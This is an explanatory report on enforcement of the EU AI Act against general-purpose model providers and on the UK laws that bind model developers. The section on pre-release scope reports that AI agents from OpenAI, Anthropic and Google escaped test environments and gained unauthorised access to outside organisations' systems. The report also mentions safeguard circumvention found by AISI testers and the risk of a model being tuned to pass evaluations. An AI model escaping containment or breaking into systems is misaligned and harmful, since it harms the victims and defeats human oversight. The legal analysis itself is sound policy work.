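The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the model's weights just to check whether a training summary is complete. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and adjust the model to pass them.

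The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and some of those evaluators work for developers, so a strict ban on experts with such ties would be hard to apply. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

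### Orders to fix or withdraw a model

Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry them out.

The first kind does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for upper-tier models. The Commission could order the developer in the example to write a missing copyright policy, but under this wording it could not as easily order the developer to comply with the duty to mitigate systemic risk. It would first have to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk.

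Oddly, the power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence before upholding the harshest measure available. Despite this gap in the wording, the developer can still be fined for breaching Article 55.

If the developer offers during a structured dialogue to repair the safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The case can then end without a fine, but the Commission can reopen the proceedings if the developer breaks the promise.

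The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It could use this power to keep a model off the market.

A provider might challenge an interim order blocking its model in court. The AI Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. The Commission based its procedural rules on Articles 92 and 101, which authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining proceedings. The provider could argue that a power to block a model goes beyond either. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the procedural rules only set out how to do so quickly.

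### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
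| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The fixed amount could be severe for small developers. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined €15 million. For breaking most of the Act's rules on AI systems, its maximum fine would be €300,000, because smaller companies face the lower of the two figures. Article 101 has no such rule, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

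Large developers may dispute whose turnover determines the maximum fine. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" without mentioning corporate groups, and OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of GPT-6 Astra. A subsidiary could argue that only its own turnover counts. The Commission would probably resist, since the maximum would otherwise depend on how a company had arranged its subsidiaries.

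A provider is liable only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access for an evaluation, even if its model complies with every rule. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the current text applies the same ceiling to them as to other breaches. If the developer in the example had a turnover of €20 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €600 million for hiding its test results, the same as for breaching the safety duties.

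The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. If the developer stopped its breach on 1 December 2026 and the Commission sent it a request two years later, the Commission would have until December 2033. Further steps could extend that to December 2036, or later if a court case suspended the period.

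### The provider's defence and the courts

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. After receiving the findings, it can also ask to see the Commission's file. The developer gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally, only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full versions, and they may not show them to their client. Neither the developer nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal documents.

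The developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine as well as check whether the Commission followed the law.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how long enforcement might take. Its main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission appears not to have announced any fine under Article 101 of the AI Act by early December 2026, when it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents.

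### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendments left the Commission's powers over models unchanged but gave the AI Office much stronger powers over certain AI systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

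For these systems, *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to preserve documents and, if it has broken the rules, to pay for the investigation. *Article 75c* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. The wording is clumsy, but the limit seems to be 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

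The Office has no equivalent powers over a model as such. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting the amount, but the sentence that creates the power covers only fines. A very rich developer could therefore choose to pay a single fine for refusing access rather than let officials examine its model.

Developers that sell both a model and a chatbot are less able to do this, because the Office can inspect them over the chatbot. The amendments let the Office use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act, which seems to include enforcing the duties on models. But if the Office inspected a chatbot mainly to get evidence about the model, the developer could accuse it of evading the narrower rules.

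### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The non-profit SaferAI estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, but that figure probably excludes the safety team.

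Christoph reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The two teams together have 72 staff, or 45% of that figure, and some of them also do other work.

The Commission does not appear to have responded directly to this estimate. It has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the two teams, the total would reach 110, which is 50 short of the estimate. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had started advertising about 40 contract positions. The preamble to the July amendments calls for enough "permanent personnel" with technical expertise, so temporary contracts would only partly meet that aim.

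The amendments also added a requirement to the Act that the AI Office have "adequate resources". The requirement sets no number and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so a breach would be hard to prove. The same amendments gave the Office more work by making it supervise chatbots and platform systems. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* had already reported in November 2025 that the Office wanted 53 more people for central enforcement and a scheme for testing new systems.

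Staff numbers matter most for evaluations. The code of practice treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests. If the Office assigned five people to each of the four compulsory risks for that long, one model would take 400 person-days, or roughly two years of one person's time. Thirty upper-tier models would take about 60 years of work, and the safety team has 38 people, who also have other work. The Office could thoroughly test a few models a year, but it will have to rely on providers' reports for most.

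SaferAI sensibly concludes from the shortage that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office would then do less to enforce the general duties, and a small developer with no copyright policy might not receive a formal request for years.

Budget and pay have also been problems for the AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AISI started with. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to AISI that year. The Office has less money for testing than AISI, even though the Office, unlike AISI, has the power to demand access to a model.

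Outside experts, including the scientific panel, can fill part of the gap. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. The Office still needs its own staff to choose the tests, check the experts' work and defend the results in court.

### What individuals cannot do

Article 89 gives only downstream providers the right to file a formal complaint about a model. The furniture shop cannot file one about the model behind its assistant, because it uses the assistant but did not build it. The customer who uses the assistant and a photographer who suspects that a developer ignored an opt-out cannot file one either.

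The public can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Its instructions exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A ChatGPT user could therefore use it to complain that the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, but not that OpenAI had published a poor summary of its training data.

The Commission's anonymous whistleblower tool covers AI models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders. An independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw would not normally qualify.

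Anyone can still write to the AI Office, and the Commission official told Soares that it takes account of concerns raised by citizens. But these provisions give that person no right to make the Commission investigate, to comment before it closes a case or to receive compensation from a fine. Someone who has suffered a loss must sue under another law, such as copyright or product liability, and prove the case without the AI Office's powers to obtain evidence.

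## Whether EU law reaches models before release

The first dispute over the AI Office's new powers concerns models that developers were still testing. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The European Commission names loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that upper-tier providers must address, so the rules are meant to prevent incidents like these. But the rules may not have applied at the time, because the AI Act ties most of a provider's duties to placing a model on the market and excludes much of what happens before release.

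### The incidents and the Commission's inquiries

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations while being tested. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported in September that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

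The Commission began with informal talks, which The Next Web reported in August. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the same day that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. She did not name the recipients (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

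By 6 December, both companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers, but it had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests and the replies.

In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI models under test interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv says such a report is required, but that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI could also argue that it had no duty to report the incident because the Act did not yet cover the models involved.

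### The argument that the Act does not apply

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes from a test.

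The Act's general scope supports the same conclusion. Article 2(1) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, it also covers "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU, but it does not extend this to models. Read literally, the Act lets a developer use a model inside its own company without taking on any duties under Chapter V. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out this reading and then argues against it.

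An unreleased model might not count as a general-purpose AI model, because the definition in Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties should apply "once" a model is on the market.

Several of the Commission's remedies also make sense only once a model is on the market. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer cannot recall a model it has never supplied. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not agreed how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, believes the Office has the powers it needs, but he too described it as able to restrict or recall models "placed on the EU market".

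### How far the exclusions extend

The testing exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the model reaches the market or the system enters service. Recital 25, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same limit to product-oriented research. A company therefore cannot keep a model outside the Act after release by still describing its work on the model as research.

Article 2(8) also keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act. The Commission might argue that a test becomes a real-world test once an agent reaches another company's systems. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Hugging Face breach was not part of any plan by OpenAI to check compliance, so the argument fits the ordinary meaning of "real world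 conditions" better than the legal definition.

Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Unlike the testing exclusion, this one still applies after the model or system enters service. Pistillo considers it narrow because a model with any other purpose does not qualify and because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

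The Act defines neither scientific nor product research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research. Finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product research.

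Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its enormous size, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific too. A developer could use that broader definition to bring more of its work within the exclusion, but it would still struggle to show that research was the model's "sole" purpose if it also planned to sell the model.

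### Risk management across a model's whole life

Article 55 requires upper-tier providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its guidelines also treat the large initial training run as the start of a model's life. Signatories to the code of practice must assess risks throughout that life and may continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

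These texts do not settle whether the Act applies before release. Pistillo distinguishes what a provider must do before releasing a model the Act covers from whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The guidelines and the code mostly address the first question, and neither can extend the Act. OpenAI could also argue that "development" in Article 55 means further training after a model's first release, which would avoid any conflict with Article 2(8).

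The notification rule in Article 52 is harder to reconcile with the view that every duty begins at release, because its two-week deadline can pass while a model is still in training.

The best reading of these provisions is that testing alone does not bring a company under the Act, but a company that sells a model must show that it managed the risks of developing it. An escape during testing would then be evidence in a case about a model on the market. This reading would also reconcile two Commission positions that seem to conflict. In September, the Commission said the duties begin with pre-training. In October, one of its officials told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase."

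The same official also argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny notes that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

This is the Commission's weakest argument. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers is not supplied to that company. Effects on the EU market help determine whether a risk is systemic, but under Article 2 they do not determine which models the Act covers. The Act does cover some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but that provision concerns systems, not models, and the victim of an attack does not "use" the attacker's output in any normal sense.

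### When internal use counts as placing on the market

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues that Pistillo draws on, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and METR estimated in May 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Acharya and Delaney, in another 2025 report that Pistillo cites, suggest that internal models may be significantly better than public ones. Companies can use internal models to help design and train the next ones.

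The Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as one example of placing on the market. Pistillo finds some support for this in other EU product rules, which treat supply in a business context as commercial activity. The EU's deforestation regulation even includes goods for use in a trader's own business. But if internal use is enough, placing on the market means almost the same as putting into service, even though the legislators used both terms.

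Pistillo therefore prefers an argument based on recital 97. To make a model useful for internal work, a developer has to give it an interface, tools and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. If staff in the EU use that system, the developer has put it into service. Under recital 97, when a provider puts into service a system that contains its own model, the model counts as being on the market. Otherwise, the Act would cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

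This is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but a court could reject it. Its crucial step relies on the preamble, which cannot create a duty that the articles omit, and Article 2 does not mention putting models into service. Pistillo also concludes that the question remains open.

Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. The exception would probably cover a model that summarises minutes of staff meetings, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial product.

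### A model the developer never releases

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model tests it in June, dislikes the results and abandons it. Article 2(8) exempts the tests from the Act, and the model never reaches the market. If an agent built on it had escaped and damaged a company in Spain, the Commission could apply Chapter V only by persuading a court that the damage itself brought the model within the Act. The Spanish company would have to rely on other laws.

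Whether the Act covers a model that the developer keeps for its own engineers depends on where they work and what they do. Use by staff in California is probably outside the Act, because putting a system into service means using it in the EU. If engineers in Paris use the model to design the next product, the developer is arguably covered through recital 97 and cannot easily call the work purely scientific. A small model that the Paris office builds only to study deception would fall under the scientific research exclusion in Article 2(6).

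Whether EU law applies before release therefore depends heavily on location, even though an agent in California can attack a server in Paris as easily as an agent in Paris can.

### A model tested first and sold later

Suppose an agent built on the model escapes in June, and the developer still puts the model on sale in the EU on 1 September. The developer could use Article 2(8) to resist a Commission order in June, but Article 55 clearly applies from September. The AI Office could then demand the records of the June tests, and a risk assessment that left out the escape would be seriously incomplete.

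The Commission could fine the developer for selling a model without properly reducing its risk of escape. It would be harder to fine the developer only for careless testing in June. If the developer had signed the code, the Office could also ask why it had judged the risks acceptable at the time, since the developer's safety framework would already have been in place.

A developer whose model behaves badly thus has some reason to delay or cancel its EU release, because it could keep using the model in the United States and avoid the duties that an EU release would trigger. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that providers can also say they have shut down one model and moved to another. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing further incidents and might require developers to restrict a model's internet access until they fix the safety problems. Article 2(8)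 would be an obstacle to such an order if the model were still unreleased.

### A released model used inside the company

The Commission's position is much stronger once the model is on the EU market. The exclusion for testing before release no longer applies, and Article 55 covers risks from the model's use, with no exception for use by the provider's own staff. The exception in recital 97 should not help the provider much either, because its duties arise from selling the model.

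The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the public one and access to more of the company's systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, the two are still the same model if they come from the same large training run. A successor from a new run is a separate model, and its developer can rely on the exclusion for testing until releasing or, arguably, deploying it.

Under the code, a signatory's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model internally, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, so a provider could still dispute whether internal use in another country creates such a risk.

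### What the Commission would have to prove

The case against OpenAI may depend on which models were involved. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had confirmed there were two, including "flagship Sol", apparently GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the incident happened, it cannot rely on the exclusion for pre-release testing for that model, though it could still do so for the other model if that one was unreleased.

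The date is another obstacle, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach before the Commission could fine model providers. The Commission would probably need to show a failing that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that failure continued after 2 August, the date would no longer be an obstacle, but the companies could try to rely on the exclusions because the research was internal.

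The Commission can fine companies for negligence under the AI Act, so neither company could defend itself just by saying that it did not intend the break-ins. The Commission would have to examine the precautions each company took before the tests began. Gori noted that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will, and he asked whether regulators should instead look at what the provider did to prevent this.

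## What UK law already requires of model developers

Several UK laws bind model developers, but they mostly apply because of specific things the developer does, such as training on personal data or selling a chatbot to consumers. No UK statute requires a developer to find out whether its model is dangerous, before or after release.

### Five principles without legal force

The government's March 2023 white paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

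- AI systems should work reliably and be safe and secure;
- organisations should be open about their use of AI and able to explain its results;
- AI should treat people fairly;
- somebody should be clearly answerable for each system;
- people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and get it put right.

The government issued these principles without a statute, so they do not bind regulators or companies. A regulator can act on them only through powers it already has. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can penalise unfair uses of personal data because the data protection law it enforces requires fairness, but it cannot fine a developer for other kinds of unfairness.

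The case for this design is that the risk from an AI system usually depends on how it is used. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the technology department's response to the white paper consultation, argued that for most AI systems it is more effective to regulate use in context than the technology itself. The government therefore created no AI regulator. According to RPC's *UK AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's overview, four existing bodies lead on regulating AI: the ICO, the media regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). RPC adds that a government plan of January 2025 shifted regulators' focus from enforcement towards promoting AI innovation in their sectors.

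### What the government proposed in February 2024

The white paper left open whether regulators should have a legal duty to have regard to the principles. Many respondents saw benefits in such a duty, but DSIT preferred to stay flexible and keep the question under review. The government expected to introduce the duty after an initial trial period, according to Data Protection Report's *UK Government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024), but it has not done so. The duty would have applied to regulators, so developers would still have had no direct obligations under the principles.

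DSIT accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models faced "the least clear legal responsibilities" and that no single regulator's remit covered such models. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates because of the model underneath. The firm would probably be liable under equality law, although the model's developer would be better placed to find the fault.

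The department therefore set out a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop these models. It suggested identifying them by both training compute and tests of dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that could change quickly. The duties might cover transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance and protection against misuse.

However, the government would legislate only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It would also need a targeted remedy that did not unduly restrict innovation or competition. These conditions are hard to satisfy, partly because the companies themselves would have to supply much of the evidence that voluntary measures are failing. That government lost office in July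 2024, and its successor has not published a bill on the most advanced models either.

### The laws that bind developers

| Law | What brings a developer within it | Who enforces it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Handling personal data | ICO | Fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Running a type of online service the Act covers | Ofcom | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
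| Consumer law | Dealing with consumers | CMA, among others | Fine of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Competition law | Restricting competition or abusing market power | CMA | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Product safety | Supplying consumer products | Office for Product Safety and Standards; local trading standards | Withdrawal or recall; prosecution |
| Product liability | Producing a defective product | The injured person, in court | Damages |
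| Copyright | Copying protected works in the UK | The rights holder, in court | Damages; court order to stop |
| Critical third parties regime | Designation by the Treasury | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority, FCA | Public censure; limits on supplying financial firms |

Where the table gives two maximum fines, the higher one applies.

### Data protection

Training a large language model on web pages almost always involves personal data, so data protection law can apply months before release. The developer needs a lawful basis for using the data. In December 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concluded that "legitimate interests" was likely to be the only basis available for data scraped from the web. To rely on it, the developer must weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

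The developer must also carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. This is the closest thing in UK law to a compulsory risk assessment for a model. But it covers the risks of using the data, so a developer could complete it properly without testing whether the model can write malware.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions made entirely by automated means, which matters more to a lender that uses a model than to the company that trained it. The Act also confirmed that commercial work can count as scientific research, which is more useful to developers because data protection law treats such research more leniently. It strengthened the ICO's investigative powers, for instance by letting it require a company to commission a technical report, but did not add a duty to supply only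 safe models.

RPC reports that in January 2026 the ICO announced a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Once in force, the code should carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts must take statutory data protection codes into account where relevant.

### Online safety

The Online Safety Act applies to search services and to services on which users share content with each other (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). A chatbot that searches the live internet can therefore be covered, while one that only generates its own answers and has no sharing function is not. For example, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

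In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers a power to close this gap. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets them extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service capable of generating AI content, including services supplied from abroad. Ministers could require providers to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content, and could give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines. Providers will have no new duties under this power until ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.

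On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to close the gap, not whether to close it (Reuters, *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots*, 2026). DCMS plans to lay the regulations before Parliament in 2027.

Some peers had wanted duties in the Act itself. An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that nobody had assessed for the risk of producing certain content, such as material promoting terrorism, but the Act contains no such offence. On 16 April the House of Lords voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on its chatbot amendments, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The government instead offered a progress report by the end of the year. Baroness Kidron, who led the attempt to keep the amendments, called this "process not action"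 and objected that the planned regulations would give parents and children no means of redress.

Even after the extension, the law will apply to services rather than to models themselves. It would cover a developer that runs its own chatbot, but might not cover one that only publishes a model's weights for download, because a file on somebody else's computer is not an internet service. The power is also limited to illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for the Online Safety Act's "priority offences", which include terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not hacking.

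### Criminal offences for image generators

Two offences in the same Act come closer to regulating the supply of a model. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 has made it a crime to make or supply a program or service for use in generating intimate images of people. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that it was made or supplied for that use. The maximum sentence is three years. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without the subject's consent, which gives developers of image models a strong reason to install safeguards and keep records of them.

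Section 72 creates a similar offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, for tools "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images. It was not yet in force in July 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes the offence as targeting models that someone has optimised for this purpose, so an ordinary general-purpose model should fall outside it. Neither offence concerns a model's wider capabilities.

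### Consumer and competition law

A developer that sells a chatbot to the public must not mislead customers about it. If the developer advertises a model as independently safety-tested when nobody has tested it, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine the developer without going to court first. Paid digital content must also be of satisfactory quality, which includes being safe. These rules apply only when a developer sells to consumers or otherwise deals with them commercially. A company that buys access to a model for its own software gets little protection from them and has to rely mainly on its contract.

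Competition law applies to developers as to any other business. The CMA can also set conduct requirements for the largest technology companies after designating them as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. Its October 2025 designation of Google in general search included AI-generated search summaries but not the Gemini assistant. Designation depends on market power, so a small company would not qualify even if its model were very dangerous.

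### Product safety and liability

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if the producers were not careless. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act covers physical products supplied to consumers. A model inside a faulty robot vacuum cleaner could therefore lead to a claim, normally against the cleaner's manufacturer, but a model supplied online probably falls outside the Act.

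This may change. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes that "product" should include software and AI systems, even when supplied digitally. A developer could then be liable for some harm because it supplied the system, though the claimant would still have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

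Product safety law lets authorities act before anyone is hurt, but it too was written mainly for physical consumer goods. A separate government consultation includes proposals for AI-enabled products, which *Tightening the net* (Sheridan, 2026) describes as "very high-level". Sheridan adds that the reforms could give people harmed by unsafe products a new right to sue without proving fault.

### Copyright

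In the UK, copying works protected by copyright to train a commercial model normally requires permission. The UK exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so it is narrower than the EU rule that lets companies mine works unless the rights holder opts out.

A developer can avoid much of this by training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty later received permission to appeal.

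The government has considered changing the law but "no longer has a preferred option", as Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

### Critical suppliers to banks

The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then make the company test its resilience, report incidents and provide information. Cloud providers are the obvious candidates, but a model developer could qualify if enough banks relied on the same model.

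The regime would then apply because of the developer's role in finance. Regulators could ask what would happen to payments if the model failed, but they would have no general mandate to examine what criminals could do with it.

### AISI's access to models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models only with their developers' consent. This arrangement grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing models before and after release. DSIT says leading companies pledged to give the institute "priority access" to their systems. Seven companies had published their safety policies before the summit at the government's request.

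At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made more detailed promises. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a framework explaining how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They did not promise to submit every model to AISI, but they agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in their risk assessments.

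Some developers give AISI much more access than an ordinary customer gets. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the work also involves AISI's American counterpart and deep access to the developers' systems.

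OpenAI described one such test when it launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Before the launch, AISI's testers found seven general ways to get around the agent's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards. But OpenAI chose whether to invite the testers and how to respond to their findings.

AISI cannot demand a model's weights, set the length of a test or delay a release. If it finds a dangerous capability, it can discuss safeguards with the developer and alert the rest of government. It does not certify models as safe, because DSIT doubted that existing methods could justify doing so.

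AISI needs nobody's permission to test a model whose weights are public. In October 2026, it published a study of open-weight protein models, which found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked, but that the effect might not survive further training. Once the weights are public, however, the developer can no longer recall the model.

AISI could also lose priority in getting early access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that under a US executive order, developers would voluntarily preview certain models for the US government before any other trusted partner. In August 2026 the UK's AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

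### A model released without a safety assessment

Suppose a London company trains a model that can break into corporate networks with little human help. The company never tests for this ability. It sells the model to businesses that want to build on it, and to British consumers as a chatbot without web search or sharing functions.

Before release, AISI could ask to test the model, and the company could refuse. The ICO could demand the impact assessment for the training data and, if the company had used personal data unlawfully, order it to stop using that data. But no UK regulator could order a test of the model's hacking abilities or postpone the launch because of them. If the company also planned to sell the model in the EU and the model's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would need a risk assessment covering cyber offence, which the AI Office could demand to see on the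 day of release.

On the day of the UK release, the CMA could act if the company had told consumers that the model was rigorously tested. If the company had said nothing about testing, the CMA would have to make the harder argument that the company had left out information consumers needed to make a decision. Ofcom could not act under the Online Safety Act because the Act does not yet cover this chatbot. Once ministers extend the Act, Ofcom could act, but only on illegal content and priority offences.

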